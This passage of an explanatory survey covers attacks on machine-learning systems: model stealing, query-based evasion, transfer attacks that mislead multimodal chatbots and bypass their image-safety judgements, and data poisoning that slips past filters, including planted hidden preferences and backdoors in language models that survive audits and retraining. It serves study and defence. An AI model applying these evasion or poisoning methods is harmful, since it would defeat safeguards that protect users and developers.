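Tramèr and colleagues used this kind of equation-solving, and a separate method for decision trees, to copy models hosted by Amazon and BigML, another machine-learning service (*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, 2016). The owner of a copied model may lose paying customers. The copy also lets an attacker craft noise on his own computer, where the owner can't see him.

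One remedy is to return labels without confidence scores. Tramèr and colleagues found that this makes copying a model less effective but doesn't prevent it, since an attacker can still train an imitation on the labels, as Papernot et al. did. According to *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017), attacks that use only labels need up to 100 times as many queries as those that use the scores to solve equations for the model's parameters.

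### The Proofpoint case

In 2019, researchers copied part of Proofpoint's commercial email filter, which wrote spam scores into the headers of messages. *CVE-2019-20634*, MITRE's entry for this case in a public catalogue of security flaws, explains that someone who collects these scores can build a copy of the classifier and learn from it how to write emails that score better.

Outsiders could read the scores because of how some customers had set up their mail servers. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains that these servers accepted messages to addresses that didn't exist and then returned them to the sender with the scores still in the header, so a sender could in effect query the system by emailing such an address.

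Accounts differ on how much this achieved. According to AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, the researchers used their copy to bypass the live system. Proofpoint rated the flaw 3.7 out of 10 ("Low"). The company pointed out that the copied score was an intermediate value that the product didn't use directly to block spam, that Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes, and that most customers also ran a newer filter that adjusted its scoring for each recipient in real time.

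Proofpoint had a commercial reason to play the flaw down, but it was right that a better score from one component doesn't guarantee that a message gets through. The company accepted that the flaw affected every version of its email protection product. The case is therefore stronger evidence for the claim about secrecy than for any claim about delivered spam.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

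An attacker who sees scores doesn't need a substitute model, because he can estimate the target's own gradient. For the applicant with a forecast of 0.55, he submits one form with debt at 0.61 and another with debt at 0.59. The forecasts are 0.5597 and 0.5399, so the forecast rises by about 0.99 per unit of debt. In general,

slope for input *i* ≈ (*p*(*x* + *h*·*e*ᵢ) − *p*(*x* − *h*·*e*ᵢ)) / 2*h*

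where *h* is a small step and *e*ᵢ means that only input *i* changes.

With three features, this takes six queries. A colour photo of 299 × 299 pixels contains 268,203 numbers, so a single gradient would take 536,406 queries, and an attack needs many gradients. Chen and colleagues (2017) reduced the number of queries by working on only some of the numbers at a time. Ilyas and colleagues report in their 2018 study of attacks with limited queries that this method could produce wrong labels of the attacker's choice for digits and small photos, and arbitrary wrong labels for larger photos.

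Ilyas and colleagues reduced the cost further by changing all the pixels at once. They took a random noise pattern *u*ᵢ, added it to one copy of the picture and subtracted it from another, and compared the scores for the label they wanted. After doing this for *n* patterns, they calculated

estimated gradient = (1 / 2*n*σ) × Σ (*p*(*x* + σ*u*ᵢ) − *p*(*x* − σ*u*ᵢ)) · *u*ᵢ

where σ sets the strength of the noise. Patterns that change the score a lot get a large weight in the sum, and patterns that barely affect it almost drop out.

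Ilyas and colleagues used 50 noisy copies for each estimate, which is very few for 268,203 numbers. Each estimate is crude, but it points in roughly the right direction on average, and the attacker takes many steps. The median attack took about 231 rounds of 50 queries. Ilyas and colleagues say their method is 100 to 1,000 times more efficient than earlier gradient estimation such as that of Chen and colleagues, but acknowledge that they made no direct comparison, partly because the two studies measured the size of the noise differently.

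### Walking along the boundary

If the lender returns only "approved" or "refused", the attacker has no scores to compare, but he can start from a form that the lender approves and move towards the one it refuses.

Suppose the lender approves a form with no debt, no late bills and the longest possible time in the job, written (0, 0, 1), but refuses the real applicant's form, (0.6, 0.2, 0.4). The decision boundary must cross the straight line between the two. The attacker submits the form halfway along, sees that the lender approves it, and then tries the midpoint between that form and the real one. After seven queries, each halving the stretch that contains the boundary, he has located it to within 1 percent of the line's length. The last approved form is about (0.577, 0.192, 0.423), with each figure within 0.024 of the real one.

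With a photo, the point where this line crosses the boundary is still a visible blend of two pictures, so the attacker has to search along the boundary for a point closer to the original. Brendel and colleagues (2018) introduced the Boundary Attack, which does this by alternating between steps that preserve the wrong label and steps towards the original picture.

Ilyas and colleagues found a substitute for the missing scores. They added random noise to the current picture many times and measured how often the system still gave it the label they wanted. A picture well inside the region for that label keeps it almost every time, while one near the boundary often loses it, so this rate can replace the score. The method takes many queries, because they used 50 samples to estimate each rate.

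The table gives the paper's results for ordinary photos, with noise of at most 0.05 per pixel and a randomly chosen wrong label. The last column is based on the price the paper quotes for Clarifai, an image-recognition company that charged $2.40 or more per 1,000 queries after a free allowance.

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries per photo | Approximate cost per photo |
|---|---|---|---|
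| Probabilities for all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 |
| The top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,480 |

Labels contain enough information for an attack, but this one needed more than 200 times as many queries when the scores were withheld. The claim that a few queries are enough is even weaker, because the 2017 evidence for it came from an easier task with larger noise.

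Ilyas and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a service that labels ordinary photos. Unlike the Google classifier in the 2017 experiments, it was a finished product trained on Google's own data. It returned a list of labels that varied in length, with confidence scores that were not probabilities, and Google didn't publish the full set of labels. The researchers started from a photo of a dog and, with a noise limit of 0.1, produced a picture that looks like a group of skiers but was labelled "dog" with a score of 91 percent. This single example shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it would work.

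### Commercial models in 2026

An attacker can avoid these queries altogether by relying on transferability, but this used to work poorly when the attacker wanted a particular wrong answer for an ordinary photo. Ilyas and colleagues cite a 2017 attack on Clarifai's classifier by Liu and colleagues, who used several models at once to build their noise. Only 18 percent of the resulting pictures had the intended effect.

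Recent results are much higher. In September 2026, *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang et al.) tested ten commercial models that accept pictures as well as text (multimodal models), including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The researchers developed the noise using three freely available models that match pictures with captions, without querying the commercial models. Each altered picture was meant to make the commercial model describe a scene the researchers had chosen instead of the one shown.

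The attack's success rate averaged 77.1 percent and ranged from 62.3 percent for MiMo V2.5 to 85.7 percent for Grok 4.3. Nie and colleagues emphasize its lead over two earlier methods that used the same three freely available models and averaged 36.2 and 44.0 percent. But they also tested two stronger earlier methods, which averaged 65.5 and 64.6 percent, so the attack beat the best earlier method by about 12 percentage points.

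The noise changed no pixel value by more than 16/255, or about 0.06, which is a fifth of the noise in the best-known 2017 results. With less noise, the average success rate on six of the ten models fell from 81.4 percent at 16/255 to 67.3 percent at 12/255 and 47.7 percent at 8/255.

To judge success, the researchers had each commercial model describe the altered picture and a real picture of the chosen scene. A language model then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.5 counted as a success. Two older attacks with the same noise limit had average success rates of only 2.1 and 0.6 percent, so descriptions seldom pass this test by chance.

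The altered pictures also lowered the average accuracy of six models on a standard set of specific questions about photos, from 60.7 to 16.1 percent. Letting a model reason for longer before answering did not reliably protect it. Against GPT-5.5, the attack succeeded 64 percent of the time without reasoning and 70 percent of the time with a lot of reasoning.

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, October 2026) reported results for an attack on three commercial models, using 100 pairs of pictures and the same noise limit of 16/255. One version of the attack never queried the target model, while the other sent it 121 queries per picture to find which parts of the picture most affected its answers.

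| Target | Success without queries | Success with 121 queries per picture |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93% | 97% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 81% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 70% |

The queries added only 4 to 6 percentage points, which could be due to chance with 100 pictures. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also used a lower threshold for success, a similarity of 0.3, so their rates can't be compared directly with those from September. People who checked 300 of the automatic similarity judgements agreed with 93.7 percent of them. Success rates were much lower on a stricter measure: the descriptions matched all three keywords assigned to the chosen scene in only 10 to 22 percent of cases, so many of the successes were only loose resemblances.

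Both studies also tested an earlier method called M-Attack, with very different results. It succeeded 96 percent of the time on GPT-5 in the October study and 29.1 percent of the time on GPT-5.4 in the September study. On Claude, it succeeded 9 percent of the time in the October study and 42.8 percent in the September study, even though the October study had the easier test. The studies used different model versions and built the noise with different models, which may explain some of the gap. None of these percentages should be read as the failure rate of a particular product. Both studies do show that noise built without access to a commercial model can often change how that model describes an image.

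These results do not necessarily conflict with the failed transfers between chatbots that Gupta and colleagues discussed. Those pictures were meant to make a chatbot break its safety rules, whereas the 2026 pictures change what it appears to see. Nie and colleagues also found that the internal representations of their freely available models were highly similar to those of two open multimodal models, and Gupta and colleagues saw pictures transfer between models with this kind of similarity.

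A model that misdescribes a picture won't necessarily take a harmful action. *ADVEDM* (2025), a study of models that control cars and robot arms, argues that earlier attacks distorted so much of the picture that the software returned an error instead of a wrong command. The researchers instead altered only how the model perceived a few objects, and reported success rates of over 70 percent in driving tasks and 64 percent with robot arms. They assumed the attacker had a copy of the component the target uses to process pictures.

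### What real attackers do

Academic and industry researchers searched a public database of AI incidents for signs that criminals use such methods, and found no incidents that stemmed from adversarial examples (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, 2023).

Apruzzese and colleagues then obtained data from a security company's phishing detector, which uses deep learning to spot websites that imitate trusted ones to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify roughly 9,000 samples, which experts had to check by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The team examined a small number of the others and found evasion tricks that had been known for decades.

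This sample could easily have missed successful gradient attacks because it contains only cases that the detector was unsure about. A strong adversarial example makes the detector confidently wrong, so it would never have reached the experts. The researchers' own answer to whether real attackers compute gradients is "We cannot prove it (yet)".

A 2021 contest better shows what skilled people do when they can choose their methods. Contestants had to get phishing pages past a detector they couldn't inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied on their knowledge of phishing rather than on gradients. The winners submitted last and the third-placed team first, so an attack that uses few queries can still take a lot of human work. In this case, a few hundred queries were enough without the methods of the 2017 attack.

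Apruzzese and colleagues also describe Facebook's spam detection, which has four layers. The first layers block large-scale attacks, such as repeated queries, and few events reach the deep-learning model at the bottom. The system's response is delayed and depends on several layers, so a spammer whose post disappears can't tell which layer caught it, or even whether a model was involved. In the 2017 experiments, by contrast, each picture went directly to the classifier, which returned a label immediately.

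Other studies of security products suggest the same. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* examined 451,000 real phishing sites. Some attackers targeted the software around the model, while others imitated harmless logos or removed the logo the detector was looking for. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of gradient attacks on network intrusion detectors, and adds that outsiders normally can't query these systems. It cites earlier work by Apruzzese for this, so it isn't independent confirmation.

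The title of Apruzzese and colleagues' paper may overstate how much it matters whether criminals compute gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker can make random changes to a file and keep whichever works best. This finds the same weaknesses more slowly. The evidence on real attackers also comes mostly from 2021 and 2022, before the attacks on multimodal chatbots described above.

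### When the threat matters

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers think in terms of costs and choose the cheapest method that works. In its simplest form, an attack pays if

*s* × *G* > *C*

where *s* is the chance of success, *G* is what the attacker gains from the wrong decision, and *C* is his cost, including his time, his queries and the risk of punishment. The attack must also pay better than simpler tricks, such as lying on a form.

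If the attacker doesn't control the input, *s* is zero. If he can't see the outputs, he can't learn from his failures and has to rely on transfer from another model. If he can't change the features freely, *s* falls. If the error brings him nothing, *G* is zero and he has no reason to attack.

The 2026 results weaken the condition about outputs only for some systems. Nie and colleagues did not need queries because free models interpret ordinary photos in much the same way as the commercial ones. Nobody publishes a comparable model of one lender's borrowers, so the condition still applies to a lender's system.

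The loan model illustrates the condition about features. Changing all three figures by 0.05 lowered *z* from 0.2 to −0.4 and got the applicant her loan. If the lender instead takes debt and late bills from a credit agency, she can alter only her time in the job. The same change of 0.05 then lowers *z* by only 0.15, to 0.05, and the lender still refuses her.

| Condition | Malware filter | Credit score | Hospital risk score |
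|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker controls the input | Yes, the whole file | Only some of the fields | Rarely |
| Attacker sees the outputs | Often, by testing files on a copy of the product | Usually one decision per application | Seldom |
| Attacker can change features freely | Partly, since the program must still work | Little, if the lender checks the fields | Very little |
| Attacker gains from the error | Yes | Yes, but he may be easy to identify | Seldom |

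A malware filter comes closest to meeting all four conditions. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* that ransomware earns money only if it gets past the victim's protection. But malware is harder to alter than a picture. An attacker can make any pixel slightly brighter and still have a valid picture, but changing one byte of a program may crash it. An attacker also can't make a command that writes a file slightly more like one that reads it. Some changes are easy, such as adding text at the end of a file, where it doesn't affect how the program runs. The noise experiments with pictures are therefore a poor guide to success rates for malware, although attackers have both a motive and an opportunity.

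Image moderation, where a model checks uploaded pictures for forbidden content, may be even more exposed. Someone trying to get a forbidden picture past the model controls every pixel and can usually see whether the picture stays online. Nie and colleagues added adversarial noise to pictures of violence, sexual content, illegal activity and shocking scenes. The noise reduced the share that GPT-5.5 recognised as unsafe from 76.3 to 9.1 percent, and the share that Claude Opus 4.8 recognised from 65.7 to 1.0 percent. However, they tested the models in isolation. A platform with several layers of defence, like Facebook's spam system, might still catch the pictures or the accounts that post them.

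Credit scoring is less suited to this kind of attack. An applicant gains from a wrong approval, but the seven queries in the boundary example would mean seven loan applications in one person's name. A broker could learn more from the decisions on hundreds of clients' applications, and more still from an online eligibility check that answers instantly without verifying the figures entered. But he hardly needs a gradient for a model with a few familiar features, since less debt obviously looks better. The harder part is committing ordinary fraud by getting a false figure past the lender's checks.

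A hospital risk score meets the fewest conditions. Suppose it predicts which patients will deteriorate, using age, blood tests and pulse. Patients don't type in these values and seldom see the score, and few people would profit from an error. Someone who broke into the hospital's network could alter the readings, but could probably change the score or the patient's record just as easily. The risk grows if money or scarce treatment depends on the score. A hospital that earns more for sicker patients has a reason to record extra diagnoses, and a doctor may exaggerate symptoms to get a patient a bed. Both would be choosing false inputs to raise the score, and would only need to know which inputs raise it. Without such an incentive, a bad score is more likely to come from a wrong unit or a reversed label in the training data than from an attack.

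## Can poisoned records be found or made harmless?

Whether a clerk or an attacker spoiled the records, the owner of a predictive system can act when records arrive, before training, during training or after it. The defences at each stage stop some attacks but not others, and those with the strongest guarantees reduce accuracy the most.

### Checking where a record came from

A cryptographic hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common standard, produces a 256-bit hash for a file of any size. Changing one pixel of a picture changes its hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. A dataset's maintainer can therefore publish the hash of every picture. A developer who downloads a picture recalculates its hash and discards the picture if the two hashes differ.

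Checking downloaded pictures against published hashes blocks the expired-domain attack that Carlini and colleagues found, because replaced pictures won't match. The check also rejects pictures that a website has merely shrunk or recompressed, so the developer loses some good data. A digital signature on the list of hashes proves who issued it, which stops an attacker who breaks into the download site from replacing both the pictures and the list. Access control limits who can change stored records, and a log of changes records who reversed a label, which makes tampering by insiders harder.

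None of this stops a false record that arrives in the normal way. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, note that changing existing data requires breaking into the system first, while adding data may take only a user account. The broker has permission to submit borrowers, so the lender would hash and sign his 500 invented ones along with the rest. The hashes would show that those records had not changed since they were hashed, but not that they were true.

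Checking every source is also impractical for the largest datasets. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes three widely used methods of building image collections, all of which draw on large amounts of unvetted outside data. One starts from 12.8 billion captioned images.

Provenance, a note of where each record came from and when, is still useful after a fraud is discovered. A lender that learns about the broker can delete everything he submitted without judging his records one by one.

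### Removing records that look odd

If a record's source is weak evidence of whether it is poisoned, the lender can examine the record itself. Many filters remove outliers, records that lie far from the others. Steinhardt and colleagues studied two such filters for data with two classes. One removes any record too far from the centroid, or average, of its class. The other measures that distance only along the line between the two centroids, because that direction separates the classes.

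They also worked out how much damage an attacker can do to a model after such a filter. Suppose there are *n* genuine records *T*, and the attacker adds *a* × *n* more. *F* is the set of all possible records that the filter would let through. Then for any choice of parameters *θ*,

worst average loss on genuine records ≤ (1/*n*) *L*(*T*, *θ*) + *a* × max over (*x*, *y*) in *F* of ℓ(*θ*; *x*, *y*)

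*L* is the total loss on the genuine records and ℓ is the loss on a single record. Training minimises the total loss on everything in the file, so the trained model's total can't exceed the total for *θ*. With *θ*, the genuine records contribute the first term and the planted ones contribute at most the second, because no planted record can have a higher loss than the worst record that passes the filter. Losses are never negative, so the trained model's loss on the genuine records alone can't exceed the total for *θ* either.

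For example, suppose some *θ* has an average loss of 0.05 on the genuine records and a loss of at most 1.5 on any record that passes. An attacker who adds 3 percent more records can then raise the average loss to at most 0.05 + 0.03 × 1.5 = 0.095.

The guarantee assumes that the training set is large enough for the loss on training records to be close to the loss on new ones, and that the filter does not remove genuine records that matter to the model. The calculation also needs a clean copy of the data and a type of loss that rules out neural networks. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore present it as a way to compare defences at the design stage, not as a guarantee for a model in use.

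They first gave the filters the true centroids, which a real defender wouldn't know. With support vector machines that told handwritten 1s from 7s or dogs from fish, no attack they tried raised the error above 4 percent, even with 30 percent poisoned data. The guaranteed limits were 7 and 10 percent. But on IMDB film reviews, 3 percent poisoned data raised the error from 12 to 23 percent. The model described each review by which of 89,527 words it contained. Most of these words reveal little about whether the reviewer liked the film, which leaves an attacker many ways to build a harmful review that the filter accepts.

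A real filter has to estimate the centroids from a file that may already contain poison. Suppose 100 borrowers who repaid have an average debt of 0.3, and the filter removes any record whose debt is more than 0.3 from the average. The upper cut-off is then 0.6. If an attacker adds 30 records with a debt of 0.69, the average rises to (100 × 0.3 + 30 × 0.69) / 130 = 0.39. The cut-off rises to 0.69, so all 30 records pass.

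Steinhardt and colleagues found this effect in their experiments. When they estimated the centroids from the poisoned data, 30 percent poison raised the error from 1 to 40 percent on the digits and from 1 to 22 percent on the dogs and fish. With up to 5 percent poison, they could still guarantee a low loss.

### How attackers get past a filter

A year later, the same three researchers showed in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) that small amounts of poison can also get past ordinary filters. They tested five: the two centroid filters, one that removes records far from their nearest neighbours, one that removes records the model fits badly, and one that removes records that don't follow the main patterns of variation in the data.

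Their attacks used two ideas. First, they put many planted records in almost the same place. The neighbour filter measured the distance to a record's fifth-nearest neighbour, so a tight cluster of planted records could pass even if it was far from all the genuine data. Koh and colleagues proved that, for a support vector machine or logistic regression with two classes, planted records at just two distinct points can do as much damage as records spread widely. Second, they treated each filter as a limit on where planted records could lie, then searched for the most harmful records within those limits.

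With 3 percent poisoned data, the error rose from 3 to 24 percent on the Enron emails and from 12 to 29 percent on the IMDB reviews. The planted records didn't have to fit the model badly, because the attacker can first choose the faulty parameters he wants and then plant records that those parameters fit well. Koh and colleagues also tested whether a stronger penalty on large weights would help, since it limits the effect of any single record. It could make the damage worse, because the model became less able to fit the planted records, and they continued to influence it.

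The attacker in these results knew the filter, the clean training data and even the test data. None of the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past the filters, because those attacks weren't designed to evade them. Outlier removal is also well suited to independent errors, such as a debt entered in pence instead of pounds. A filter therefore helps a lender more against clerical errors than against a skilled attacker, though it may still miss a clerical error such as a reversed label on an ordinary borrower.

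### Filters for text and pictures in 2026

Poisoned text can be even harder to spot, because fluent text that suits the subject gives a filter few signs of tampering to detect. Furukawa and Oprea, whose attack made a fine-tuned chatbot reveal other contributors' questions, mixed 100 poisoned examples into 5,040 clean ones and tried to find them. They ran three programs that detect unusual text, each on the questions, the answers and the two together, and asked a language model to judge the quality of every example.

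They measured the results with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged examples that really are poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned examples that the filter flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best filter scored 0.378 out of a possible 1. It caught 38.8 percent of the poisoned examples (recall), and 36.9 percent of the examples it flagged were poisoned (precision). Five of the ten set-ups found no poisoned examples. The language model scored 0.024, and only 1.7 percent of the examples it flagged were poisoned. Picking examples at random would have worked about as well, since 1.9 percent of the file was poisoned.

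The poisoned questions all followed the same template, and Furukawa and Oprea removed duplicate texts before running the three detection programs. This weakens the test, because a filter that counted repeated questions might have done better.

In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built a filter that looks for repetition in collections of pictures paired with text. They reasoned that a few poisoned examples can change a model trained on a huge collection only if they all push it the same way. An attacker can make each example look normal, but he can't remove this shared push without weakening his attack. The filter looks for patterns the push may leave, such as one phrase attached to pictures that look nothing alike, or a picture whose text has little in common with the texts of similar pictures. It ranks every example on six measures of these patterns, removes those that rank high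 on several, and works out from the data how many to remove.

TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4 percent of the poisoned examples and 5.4 percent of the clean ones across 19 versions of different attacks. After this filtering, 13 of the 19 versions worked at most 1 percent of the time. These figures are far better than those for the crowdsourced text, though the data and attacks were different. But at the same rates, a collection of a million pairs with 1,000 poisoned ones would lose 984 poisoned pairs and about 54,000 clean ones. Li, Xiao and colleagues also report that TraceGuard removes good data from collections with no poison, and that it can fail against attackers who know how it works.

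*Securing Self-supervised Data Curation* instead uses a classifier trained on examples of known attacks. Gupta and Passerone tested it on 176,200 images and three attacks. They suggest adding a detector for each new attack, but this helps only once defenders have examples of that attack.

In some cases there may be no suspicious record to find. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used a language model with a hidden liking for a politician, a country or a religion to write the answers in a fine-tuning dataset. They deleted every answer that mentioned the subject or seemed to favour it, but other models trained on the remaining answers still picked up the liking. None of the 11 data-level defences they tested consistently stopped the effect, including one in which another model reworded every answer and one in which a language model with a full description of the attack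 filtered the data.

Most of these experiments used a fully poisoned dataset. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean examples, the strength of the effect depended on the share of examples that were poisoned, whereas the backdoors in Souly and colleagues' study depended on the number. A single user who contributes 100 of 5,000 examples would therefore probably achieve little. The finding matters more to a developer who takes a complete dataset from one supplier, and who may learn more from the supplier's identity than from anything in the text.

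### Training that tolerates bad records

A developer who can't find the bad records can try to limit their influence on training. Jagielski and colleagues, who poisoned the models of house prices, loans and drug doses, proposed a method called TRIM. It looks for the parameters *θ* and the set *I* of *m* records that together give the smallest loss:

minimise over *θ* and *I* the sum Σ over *i* in *I* of (*f*(*x*ᵢ) − *y*ᵢ)²

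The program fits a model to some of the records, finds the *m* records with the smallest errors under that model, fits a new model to those, and repeats until the result stops changing. A poisoned record can stay in the set only if it lies close to the fitted line, and Jagielski and colleagues argue that such a record does little harm.

The straight-line example shows how this can go wrong. Five genuine points lie on a line with slope 1, and the bad record is at (10, 0). If the program starts by fitting a line to all six records and keeps the five with the smallest errors, it drops the genuine point (4, 4). It fits a new line to the remaining five, but (4, 4) still has the largest error, so the program stops with a slope of about −0.08. Normally, the program starts from a random set of records. Here there are six possible sets of five, and only the one without the bad record leads to the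 true line. That line has a loss of zero, so trying all six sets would identify it as the best, but with thousands of records there are too many sets to try.

The user also has to tell TRIM how many records to ignore. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* found that TRIM's success depends heavily on this guess. If the guess is too low, some poison stays in, and if it is too high, TRIM discards genuine records that may be useful. Either mistake raises the error on new data. A lender who doesn't know about the broker has little basis for guessing 0.5 percent.

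### Putting the decision to a vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) shows how to guarantee individual predictions against poisoning without guessing which records are bad. The method divides the training data into *k* parts, trains one model on each, and has the models vote on every new input. A hash of each record determines its part, so adding or removing one record never moves another. Each inserted or deleted record therefore affects only one model, and so changes at most one vote.

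Suppose 100 models vote on a loan application, 70 for approval and 30 for refusal. Each model that switches sides lowers the leader's count by one and raises the other by one, so it narrows the gap of 40 by two. After 20 switches the vote is 50 to 50. If ties go to approval, the decision stands, so no 20 inserted or deleted records can change it. In general, the number of insertions and deletions that a decision can survive is

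⌊(votes for the leader − votes for the runner-up − *t*) / 2⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down, and *t* is 0 if the leader wins ties and 1 if the runner-up does. If ties went to refusal, the result would be (70 − 30 − 1) / 2 = 19.5, which rounds down to 19. Altering a record counts as deleting one and inserting another, so a decision that survives 20 insertions or deletions survives 10 alterations.

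The lender can calculate this on the file it already has. If that file contains at most 20 planted records, training without them would have led to the same decision, whatever the records look like and however cleverly the attacker chose them. The guarantee is only that the planted records didn't change the decision, which may still be wrong.

Even if every model agrees, the guarantee can't exceed *k*/2 records. To withstand the broker's 500 invented borrowers, the lender would need at least 1,000 models, each trained on about 100 of its 100,000 loans. A hundred loans might be enough to fit a formula with four parameters, but all 1,000 models would have to agree, and they probably wouldn't for an applicant close to the cut-off.

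Models with more to learn lose more accuracy when they have less data. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results. The last column shows the largest number of insertions or deletions for which at least half of the test pictures are guaranteed to be classified correctly.

| Task | Training pictures | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Guarantee for half the pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
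| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| Small photos (CIFAR-10) | 50,000 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Small photos (CIFAR-10) | 50,000 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Small photos (CIFAR-10) | 50,000 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

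Each of the 3,000 digit models was trained on only about 20 digits and was wrong half the time, but their combined vote was right 93 percent of the time. On the small photos, voting among 50 models protected half the pictures against just nine poisoned records and was only 70 percent accurate. The ordinary network that Ilyas and colleagues trained on the same photos was 95.3 percent accurate.

The defense loses much less accuracy if the attacker can change only labels, as with false spam reports. Every model can then learn from all the pictures without their labels, and only the labels have to be divided among the models. With 1,000 models on the small photos, this version was 89.0 percent accurate and protected half of the pictures against 392 changed labels.

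### Why voting doesn't suit one large language model

Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tried the method on 1.28 million pictures in 1,000 classes. A single model was 52.5 percent accurate, a vote among three models 35.9 percent, and a vote among 16 models 18.3 percent. Even when all 16 models agree, the vote can guarantee an answer against no more than eight poisoned records.

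The amount of data, rather than the computing power needed for training, limited the number of models. Wang and Feizi made each model smaller to match its share of the data, so training all 16 took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 for the single large model, though classifying the test pictures took six to eight times as long. As a rule of thumb, they suggest dividing the size of the dataset by the number of examples one model needs to do the task well, which gives roughly the number of models a developer can use.

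A better algorithm may not improve protection much. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on how much poison any defence can withstand. If the conjecture is true, voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection, provided its models learn from as few examples as possible.

In practice, voting can weaken attacks far larger than those the guarantee covers. Wang and Feizi planted a backdoor with a large black square as the trigger. With 32 poisoned pictures, the attack worked 70 percent of the time on a single model and 23 percent on a vote among 16 models. With 1,281 poisoned pictures, it worked 99 percent of the time on both. When the trigger was a single pixel, an attack with 3,843 poisoned pictures worked 81 percent of the time on one model and 2 percent on the vote. According to Wang and Feizi, a backdoor needs a certain number of poisoned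 examples to work, and splitting the data leaves each model with too few.

That fits Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned documents matters for language models. If a developer split the training text among 16 models, each would receive about 16 of the 250 poisoned documents, and in their experiments even 100 were too few to poison a model. Nobody seems to have tested this, and Wang and Feizi's experiments covered only pictures.

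A guarantee against 250 documents would require at least 500 language models in full agreement. Dividing the 260 billion training tokens of the 13-billion-parameter model in Souly and colleagues' study among 500 models would leave each with about 520 million. The developer would also have to run all 500 to produce each word of an answer. When several words could reasonably come next, the votes would split, and the small lead would provide little or no guarantee. A company that trains one large model on all its text gets a much more capable product but loses this protection.

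### Finding and removing a backdoor after training

*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists three things defenders try to do after training: detect a poisoned model, spot inputs that contain a trigger, and change the model so that it behaves properly. The methods it describes usually require access to the model's parameters and a small set of clean data. A company that rents a model through a website does not have access to the parameters.

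For each class in an image classifier, a defender can search for the smallest change that makes the model assign pictures of every kind to that class. If a tiny patch is enough for only one class, it may be a trigger. The search is much harder for a chatbot, since the defender knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour to look for. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token triggers. Ordinary accuracy tests don't help either, as Hu and colleagues showed with their poisoned agents.

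Draganov and colleagues tested whether they could detect the likings they had planted in the finished models. They asked some models directly about their favourite things, had another language model conduct long interrogations, and gave models the beginning of a sentence to complete, such as "My loyalty is to". These audits sometimes revealed an attack. They worked less well when the liking appeared only after a password, which is when a developer most needs them. The sentence-completion test also requires a model whose parameters are public.

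Further training does not reliably remove backdoors. It almost erased some of those that Souly and colleagues planted, but the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* and in the largest of Hu and colleagues' agents survived.

In all of these studies the researchers knew the trigger, so they could check whether the repair had worked. A developer who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know its trigger can't run that check. The model may pass every test because the backdoor is gone or because no test contained the trigger.

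The surest repair is to delete the bad records and train again, either from scratch or from a copy of the model saved before those records were added. Both require knowing which records are bad. A lender that tracked where each record came from can retrain its four-parameter formula in seconds. The developer of a large language model may have to repeat months of training, even if the poison came from a few hundred web pages.

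## Can a deployed model be made to withstand crafted noise?

Deleting bad records and retraining doesn't protect a model against crafted noise, which causes errors even in models trained on accurate data. A developer can instead train the model to resist noise up to a chosen size, or add checks that make an attack harder to prepare. Both help, but the best-defended classifier on a public leaderboard still misclassifies about a quarter of small photos under attack.

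### Training on the worst noise

Adversarial training, in the early form that Papernot and colleagues tested in 2017, used noise made in a single step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its modern form by writing it as one problem inside another:

min over *θ* of the average of [ max over *r* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *r*, *y*) ]

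where no component of *r* may exceed ε. The inner problem belongs to the attacker, who looks for the noise *r* that raises the loss *L* on input *x* as much as possible. The outer problem belongs to the developer, who looks for the parameters *θ* that keep this worst loss low, averaged over all inputs *x* and their correct labels *y*.

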